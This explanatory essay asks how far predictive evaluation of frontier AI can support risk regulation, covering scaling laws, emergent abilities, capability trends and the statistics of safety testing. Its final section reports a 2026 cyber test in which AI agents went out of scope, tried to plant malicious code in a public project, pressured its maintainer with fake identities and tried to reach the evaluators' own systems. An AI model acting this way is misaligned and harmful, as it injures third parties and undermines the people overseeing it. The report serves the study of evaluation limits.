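# Risk Assessment and Regulation Under Deep Uncertainty: What Predictive Evaluation of AI Can and Cannot Support

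## What makes a danger deeply uncertain, and why does that trouble regulators?

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, in order to decide whether to allow the activity that might cause it. Regulators of food, medicines, banks and dams all use some version of it. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, also uses it, defining risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*). The method works well for harms that have been observed many times, but much less well for new technologies. The most capable AI systems are a hard case because their abilities, behaviour and effects are all difficult to foresee.

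The method is appealing partly because a regulator who can rank dangers can focus inspectors' time on the worst and leave the rest alone. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policy makers worried that too many rules were burdening industry. Fry lists five tasks, taken from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: identify who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort activities into categories, and assign staff, money and rules to each category. A regulator can't do the last two without a usable assessment of the risk.

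### An ordinary risk assessment

Risk assessment starts by identifying a hazard, which is a thing's capacity to do harm. It then estimates the risk, which also depends on how much of the thing people are exposed to. IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), published that July, covers both steps for aspartame, a sweetener used in diet drinks. The cancer agency IARC classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, based on limited evidence. JECFA, an expert committee on food additives, kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An adult weighing 70 kilograms would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed it. The two findings are compatible because IARC assessed the hazard and JECFA assessed the risk.

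A dam shows the full calculation. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) describe how a US federal agency assesses some 360 dams and dikes in the western states. Engineers first write down each way in which a dam could fail, as a story. In one sample story, water seeps through fractured granite and scours soil from the base of the dam. The cavities upstream and downstream join up, emergency repairs fail, the crest collapses and the reservoir escapes. The engineers split the story into events, estimate the probability of each event given the ones before it, and multiply:

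P(failure) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁ … Eₙ₋₁)

Here E₁ is the trigger, such as an unusually high reservoir, and the other events are the dam's responses. Multiplying the yearly probability of failure, P, by the number of people who would die, L, gives the expected deaths a year from that story. Adding up the stories gives a figure for the whole dam:

expected deaths a year = L₁P₁ + L₂P₂ + … + LₘPₘ

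A worked example in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) gives best estimates of about 0.003 a year for the chance of failure and about 0.1 a year for expected deaths. The low estimate of expected deaths is 0.005 a year and the high estimate is 1.6, more than 300 times as large.

The agency then compares its figures with two limits: one failure in 10,000 years, and 0.001 expected deaths a year. Together they mean that a dam whose failure could kill 100 people has to be ten times less likely to fail than one that could kill ten. The rationale for the first limit is simple enough. An average US resident has about a 0.009 chance of dying in any given year, from all causes, which is 90 times the limit, so living below a dam that just meets it adds little. In the worked example the 300-fold spread turns out not to matter, because even the low estimate is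 about five times too high. (The limits are guidelines. Engineers may argue in writing for leaving a dam above the line alone, or for repairing one below it.)

All of this relies on experience. The agency bases its fatality rates on roughly 60 past cases spanning a century. None involved the sudden flooding of a very large city, so the agency sometimes uses simulations for that scenario. Where it lacks statistics, it asks experts, but their subjects are seepage, concrete and earthquakes, which engineers have long studied.

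### Risk, uncertainty and outcomes that nobody has listed

The economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of what changes when that experience is missing. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records. A fire insurer cannot predict which house will burn, but the number of fires among a hundred thousand houses is steady enough to set a premium. For Knight, such a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". True uncertainty arises when nobody can assemble a group of similar instances, usually because the situation is close to unique.

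Knight accepted that people often assign probabilities to unique events and then treat them like any other probability. The problem is that these numbers have different evidence behind them. A fire insurer's estimate of five per cent summarises thousands of fires, while an expert's estimate of five per cent for an unprecedented event summarises an opinion, though possibly a very good one. The boundary between Knight's two categories, risk and uncertainty, is also blurred. Dam safety falls somewhere between them, because every dam has unique geology but seepage through granite is familiar.

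*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the policy research institute RAND, extends the idea. It calls uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that relate the driving forces to one another, the probabilities to put into those models, or how to value the possible outcomes. The first item makes an important addition to Knight's account, because people can be wrong about how the world works as well as about the odds. Most forecasts of passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel, the rail link between Britain and France, left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price response of the ferry companies. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still did not carry the predicted traffic. More detailed statistics on existing ferry passengers would not have corrected a model that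 omitted low-cost airlines.

The clause about agreement also matters, because two experts with confident but incompatible forecasts leave a regulator about as badly off as two experts who admit they do not know.

The policy analyst Warren Walker and colleagues define deep uncertainty in much the same way and place it at the top of a scale. At the lower levels, people can assign probabilities to outcomes, as when they choose which supermarket queue to join. Higher up, they can describe a few plausible futures but don't know how likely each one is, as when they keep an umbrella in the car in case it rains. At the top, analysts face a great many plausible futures, or know only that they don't know what could happen.

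i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* uses "deep uncertainty" in its more usual sense, where analysts can list the plausible futures and outcomes but cannot rank them by likelihood or importance. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier AI presents a harder problem because nobody can complete the list. They contrast it with drug safety. Doctors may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how it harms the patient. That knowledge took more than a century of work on diagnosis, vocabulary and reporting. AI has no comparable catalogue of harms, and one based only on past incidents will miss those that have not happened yet. Knight partly anticipated this problem when he allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they could hardly be called errors of judgment.

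The dam formula shows why a missing outcome is worse than a poorly measured one. The agency requires its engineers to work out a failure scenario fully before they put a number on it, so a scenario that nobody has thought of adds zero to the sum. It also does not widen the range between the low and high estimates, which means readers cannot tell from the final figure that anything is missing.

Carpenter and colleagues may overstate the contrast a little. People have described many possible AI harms, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, finds robust evidence for some of them, including harms from AI-generated media. The evidence for others, especially those that depend on future abilities, consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. It seems better to treat deep uncertainty as a property of particular questions than of AI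 as a whole. A question is deeply uncertain when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the full list of possible outcomes. Disagreements over how to value the outcomes make decisions even harder, but better prediction would not settle them.

Regulators need an estimate of risk to enforce a limit on it or to concentrate on the worst offenders. Under deep uncertainty, if a company submits a low estimate and its critics a high one, both may be sincere, and no record of past cases can show who is right. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that under these conditions advice based on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Fry says that certain AI technologies pose deep uncertainties more than "risks". There are rules for choosing without probabilities, but a law that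 defines risk as probability combined with severity leaves little room to use them.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities are at or near the highest reached so far. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. It is hard to foresee what such a model will do, in large part because of how companies make it.

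A model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network processes enormous quantities of text. At each step it predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct answer more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, on which a value of ten corresponds to the uncertainty in the roll of a fair ten-sided die. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

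In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, such as writing programs that must pass a set of checks. A grader, often another piece of software, scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international assessment, reports that improvements in ability come increasingly from work after the initial training.

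Finally, the company releases the model inside software that connects it to tools, such as web search, a computer on which it can run programs, or a customer's email account. With these tools, a model that could only answer questions can carry out long tasks, and customers will try it on jobs that nobody at the company had in mind.

No one writes a specification of what an AI model will be able to do. An engineer can design a spillway to a required capacity, but an AI developer chooses the size of the network, the text, the tasks and the scoring, which influence the model's abilities without fixing them. A developer who wants a model that is good at chemistry can add chemistry texts and problems, but has to test the model to find out how good it has become and what else it has learned. Reading the numbers that make up the finished model can't replace testing, because they aren't labeled by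 function. Zanotti and colleagues note that general-purpose systems can perform tasks for which nobody specifically designed or trained them, which also makes it hard to anticipate how people will use and misuse them.

So a regulator has to rely on predictive evaluation: tests or calculations from which people infer something that they have not yet observed.

### The three predictions a regulator would want

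To treat a frontier model like a dam, a regulator would need to predict three things in turn.

The first prediction is what the finished model will be able to do, given the compute, data and methods planned for its training. Any rule that requires permission or precautions before training depends on this prediction. If it is wrong, the rule will burden some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, and the regulator will learn which only after the models exist and can be stolen.

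A rule that lets a company release a model once it has passed certain tests also relies on the inference that the model will behave in customers' hands much as it did in the tests. Carpenter and colleagues quote an earlier warning that nobody can fully anticipate how a model will behave in use before its release, partly because users may find new applications and new ways of prompting. If the inference is wrong, passing the tests certifies very little. It may even do harm if customers drop their own precautions because a regulator has approved the product.

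The last prediction is from a model's behaviour to harm in the world. Zanotti and colleagues use disaster planning's division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For an earthquake, these are the tremor, the people and buildings in the zone, and how well the buildings stand up. Even if a regulator knew exactly how often a model would give useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, the number of deaths would still depend on how many people asked with bad intentions, how many of them had a laboratory, and how quickly the authorities noticed. Without at least rough estimates of those quantities, the regulator cannot tell whether a model exceeds a maximum level of expected harm.

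The three predictions form a chain, like the events leading to a dam failure, and their errors multiply in the same way. If analysts could place each prediction within a tenfold range, the range for the final answer could span a factor of a thousand. The calculation can still show whether the answer is above or below the limit if the whole range lies on one side of it, as it did for the dam with the 300-fold spread, but not if the limit falls inside the range.

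A regulator does not have to attempt all three at once. A regulator who cannot forecast a model's abilities from its training plan can wait and test the finished model, and one who distrusts the tests can watch what happens after release. Each delay improves the evidence but leaves fewer options. A regulator can prevent a model from existing before it is trained, but nobody can recall the copies once a company has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

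## Can an AI system's abilities be predicted before it is trained?

Companies can quite precisely forecast a planned model's pretraining loss, which measures its error in predicting text. But regulators are worried about abilities, such as writing software that breaks into other people's computers, and forecasts of abilities have been much less reliable.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used in training it. Developers find one by experiment. They train a series of small models by the same method, note the compute C and the final loss L of each, and look for a curve that passes close to all the points. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve that the company used for GPT-4, its leading model at the time:

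L(C) = aCᵇ + c

The developers estimate a, b and c from the small runs. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the company used, since nobody can always guess the next word of a novel. The developers then forecast a large model's loss by putting its planned compute into the fitted formula.

If b were −0.05 (an invented value), each tenfold increase in compute would cut the first term by about 11 per cent, and four such increases would leave 63 per cent of it. This progress is slow and expensive, but regular. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that researchers have traced such curves over a more than ten-million-fold range of compute. Still, developers fit the curve to past results rather than deriving it from a theory, so they have no guarantee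 that it will continue. It also covers only models trained in much the same way.

OpenAI tested the method on GPT-4. Shortly after the main training run began, the company predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, without using any partial results from the run. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

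The company also forecast something closer to an ability, namely how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a collection called HumanEval. This time it extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and assumed that the average logarithm of the pass rate follows a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

Here α and k are positive numbers that the developers again estimate from the smaller models. OpenAI registered its forecasts before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. However, GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

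These predictions were successful, and OpenAI committed to them in advance. But the method uses the logarithm of a model's pass rate, which developers cannot estimate if a small model never solves a problem. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given enough attempts. This excludes tasks that existing models cannot do at all, which are the tasks a regulator mostly wants to know about.

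OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the stakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The real question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won, so a model that has picked up the wrong rule will judge the bet by its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, which suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it reversed the trend.

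### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears abruptly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of cases. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³, roughly five times as much compute, so the point at which one family improved would not have accurately predicted the point for the other.

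Their most instructive example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was at fault, and proposed a different design. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and PaLM beat chance. GPT-3 had apparently failed for lack of scale, and the people who knew it best had misjudged the cause.

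Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. One gives credit only when the whole answer matches the target exactly. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only when the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

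Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of a correct answer is p²⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | about 12% |
| 0.95 | about 36% |
| 0.99 | about 82% |

Accuracy on each step rises by about a quarter from the top of the table to the bottom, while the chance of a correct answer rises about seventyfold. On a graph of correct answers, a steadily improving family of models will therefore seem to acquire the skill all at once, and weaker models will seem to have no skill at all. A model with a step accuracy of 0.60 would get about one answer in 27,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of a few hundred questions.

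Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, scores for the same outputs rose smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric, and they knew of no earlier reports of emergence in such networks. They accept that mistakes on different steps are not independent, but the simple formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

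All this explains a jump after it has happened, but to forecast one, a regulator would need to know in advance which task matters, how many steps it has, how accurate the planned model will be on each step, and how much its mistakes cluster. Small errors in those inputs can change the forecast greatly. If the forecast of step accuracy is 0.95, give or take 0.02, the chance of completing 20 steps could be anywhere from 23 to 54 per cent. For 100 steps, it could be anywhere from 0.07 to about 5 per cent.

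Wei and colleagues had already run into this difficulty on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on the correct answer improved while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would jump. Strict marking is also sometimes appropriate. An attack program with 19 correct steps out of 20 will often fail, so the graph with the jump may be the relevant one for a regulator concerned with harm.

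The choice of metric does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability that a model gives to the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on addition that differed only in their random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting weights. Their results formed separate clusters of success and failure, again on a continuous measure. If frontier models behave this way, a forecast based on the average of many small runs could be right about the average but wrong about the one large model that the company trains.

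The dispute has narrowed since 2023 but is not settled. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps in ability but not all, and researchers still cannot tell which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

### How often can task scores be extrapolated?

A regulator would want to know how often extrapolation works, which the striking examples common in arguments about emergence don't show. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had concluded that language models scale reliably. As pretraining loss fell, scores on 18 of the tasks (39 per cent) followed a simple curve that a forecaster could extend. On the other 28, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, varied erratically,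 showed no trend, or rose abruptly.

Seemingly harmless details also changed the results. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text, and changing that text could reverse which collection looked better. Lourie and colleagues also examined ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, and found visibly different trends on three of them. On a quiz about common sense, one group found a clean curve, while the other found scores that rose and fell. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other things.

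The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of models and tasks, so it would be a mistake to assume it holds for frontier models. Lourie and colleagues say their finding holds under current practice and that better techniques may overcome the difficulty. One known obstacle is the multiple-choice format. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024) traces the unpredictability of these tests to the probability that models assign to wrong options. A model can assign more probability to the right answer than its predecessor did and still answer incorrectly because the probability of a wrong answer has risen even more.

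Some forecasting techniques have improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to forecast scores from the records of many earlier training runs. Over 66 tasks, its forecasts of accuracy were off by 1.99 per cent on average, against 3.56 per cent for a standard type of curve, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. However, it needs a model's scores from earlier in its training, so a company could use it to forecast the rest of a run, but a regulator who has to decide before the run starts could not. A low average error over 66 tasks also does not rule out a large error on the most important one.

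Another approach is to forecast loss first and then infer abilities from loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports encouraging evidence that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and architecture. But most companies try to improve their data from one generation of models to the next, and those that do can't rely on this result. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites earlier experiments in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance.

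### Forecasts from trends over time

Forecasters can also ignore the details of training and extrapolate from how results have improved over time. The best-known graph of this kind comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. It shows each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes half of the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. By January 2026, its estimate for the period since 2023 was every 4.3 months. If the horizon starts at one hour, after two years it would reach about 11 hours at the older rate and about 48 hours at the newer one.

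Even the current value is hard to measure. In its January revision, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper bound for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but METR still described the ranges as very wide. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

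METR's tasks may also be tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is evidence against using the trend to forecast what AI will do in an office. It does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks.

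The research group Epoch AI tested trend lines more systematically in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each of four sets of results, then checked how well each curve predicted the later part, mainly over the following six months. Three of the four measures showed a clear acceleration, best described by two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which generate a long chain of working before they answer) and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts at writing a working program and have no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

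Several of the other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. This is a serious problem for long-range forecasts, because two curves can be almost indistinguishable over six months and far apart after five years. One of the eight candidates, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

Trends in averages can also miss a jump in a particular ability, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compares the model with a straight line through results since early 2025. The benchmarks mostly test exploit development, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months,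 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A regulator who timed new safeguards to the trend would have introduced them about seven months late.

It is less clear whether the model was also much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but the organisations were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put the model roughly on the existing trend on Epoch AI's general index, which combines 37 benchmarks. If those estimates are right, a forecaster could have predicted the average correctly and still been off by seven months on exploits.

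### Has progress itself sped up?

Trend forecasts assume that the pace of progress will stay the same or change in a regular way. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of progress. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees over eleven weeks. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

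According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

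The forecast for the following year depends on what caused the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why that would matter in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Abilities depend on both computing power and methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, AI has to speed up the labour four to nine times, which is the square of the speed-up in methods. Better models could then speed up the work again, and the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

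The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of progress in OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when AI coding assistants were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, so their later doubling might be the same one-off speedup, about a year late. If so, progress should continue at the new pace without accelerating further.

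METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but this does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can adopt a new training method without buying computers any faster. The redacted evidence may favour one explanation. From the public figures alone, a regulator could not tell whether to expect steady progress or an explosive feedback loop, and would mostly have to wait to find out.

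It can be hard to tell even whether a company's models have already crossed a threshold. Anthropic set an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed it by mid-July, although METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

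### What a company could tell a regulator before training

A company that applies for permission to train a model could give a good estimate of the model's pretraining loss if the method and data stay close to those of the company's smaller runs. It could also roughly predict the model's average score across many established tests, because surprises on individual tasks partly cancel out. That prediction is most useful a few months ahead, and even then a new training method can make it inaccurate.

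The largest gap is later training, because a scaling law for pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which later training brought out latent abilities, so models with similar training compute varied widely. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured also coincided with heavier reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. A company may not have settled its plans for later training when it applies for approval, and it can train the model further after the regulator has approved it.

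Forecasts of a particular ability, or of when it will arrive, are too unreliable for a permit to depend on them alone. They work best when smaller models already have the ability to a slight degree and a test for it exists. Developers can then measure the smaller models' low success rates and extrapolate to a larger model, as OpenAI did for programming problems. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, developers have no earlier results to extrapolate from, and the company's permit application will not mention it.

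## What can tests of a finished system show, and what can they miss?

Once a company has trained a model, testers can give it a dangerous task and see whether it succeeds, instead of guessing its abilities from a training plan. They learn more from a success than from a failure. If the model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, and didn't just exploit a flaw in the scoring software, they know it can break into such networks. If it fails, they know only that this version failed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it.

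### Why a failed test of ability sets only a lower bound

A model's best test result is a lower bound on its ability. How far its true ability exceeds that bound depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says in its *Incident Report* of August 2026 that its staff gave models access to the open internet in cyber tests, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. With the filters on, they would have measured the filters as well as the model.

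Test results also depend on the software around the model. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that scaffolding, which connects a model to tools and organises its work into steps, is still a key factor in advancing what AI systems can do. A model that fails a task with one team's scaffolding may succeed with another's, including scaffolding written after the test.

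Companies also keep improving their models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests from April 2026. The model did much better than its predecessors on multi-step attacks, but it did not solve one of AISI's two cyber ranges (simulated networks that an agent must work through). AISI then received a later saved version of the same model (a newer checkpoint). Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed the unsolved range in 3 of 10 attempts. By the middle of May, a regulator would have been wrong to treat the April result as an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

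Chance can also hide an ability. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and an attacker with access to the model can keep trying until it succeeds.

A failed test still gives some evidence of how far a model is from an ability. A model that can't get past the first stage of a task, even with good tools and many attempts, is probably further away than one that fails at the last stage. But testers have only their experience with earlier models to judge how wide a margin is safe, and that experience can be a poor guide when training methods change.

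### How many clean trials are enough?

A model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so. To find out how often it does, testers have to put it in situations where it could misbehave and count the failures. AISI calls measuring this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what a model can do.

Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want to know how high p could be without making a clean record very surprising, so they find the value of p at which the probability of a clean record is 5 per cent:

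(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in n tests, so 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a product with ten million uses a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
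|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30,000,000 | one in ten million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be well below the upper bound, or even zero. But 1,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out a rate that would matter a great deal. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of passing a 1,000-trial test without a failure. At 10 million uses a day, it would then fail about 1,000 times a day.

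A thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if they were rude replies and a disaster if they were usable instructions for a poison. For the worst failures, a regulator would want a bound near the bottom row of the table. That takes about 30 million trials without a failure, and the company would have to repeat them for each new version of the model. When each trial is an agent working for hours on a computer network, testers can run dozens or perhaps thousands, but not millions.

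### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to find

A test can show how close a model came to failing, as well as how often it failed. Two models may both refuse a dangerous request a hundred times in a row, even though one was close to complying every time and the other was not. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

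They work with what they call a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that particular query will show the unwanted behaviour. It can be tiny without being zero. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same query many times, or, for one specific answer, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to each word. Most of the danger comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to include worse ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows a power law:

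−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

They estimate C and k from the ten riskiest queries in a small test, then put in the number of queries expected in real use. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 10⁶ answers, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 460 answers, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

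Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72 per cent across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries, instead of the riskiest ten, did so 72 per cent of the time. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist a shutdown, though such answers may be poor predictors of what an agent does.

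This improves on counting failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a regulator enforcing a numerical limit. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while going from a test of 1,000 queries to ten million uses would require a ten-thousandfold one. Jones and colleagues think their method would work for larger extrapolations, but they could not check because finding the true answer would have taken millions or billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the simulated real-world queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

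So the forecasts, like the rule of three, assume that the trials resemble real use. The rule also assumes that trials don't affect one another, and a regulator who relies on either method has to assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

### A cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents went outside the scope of the test and targeted real people and organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence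 of resulting harm.

Earlier tests had given some warning. In one, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. But AISI says it "did not anticipate" the extent and severity of the July actions. It had given agents internet access so they could download tools, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reassess quickly enough. It also had not told the agents not to deceive people, because such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended.

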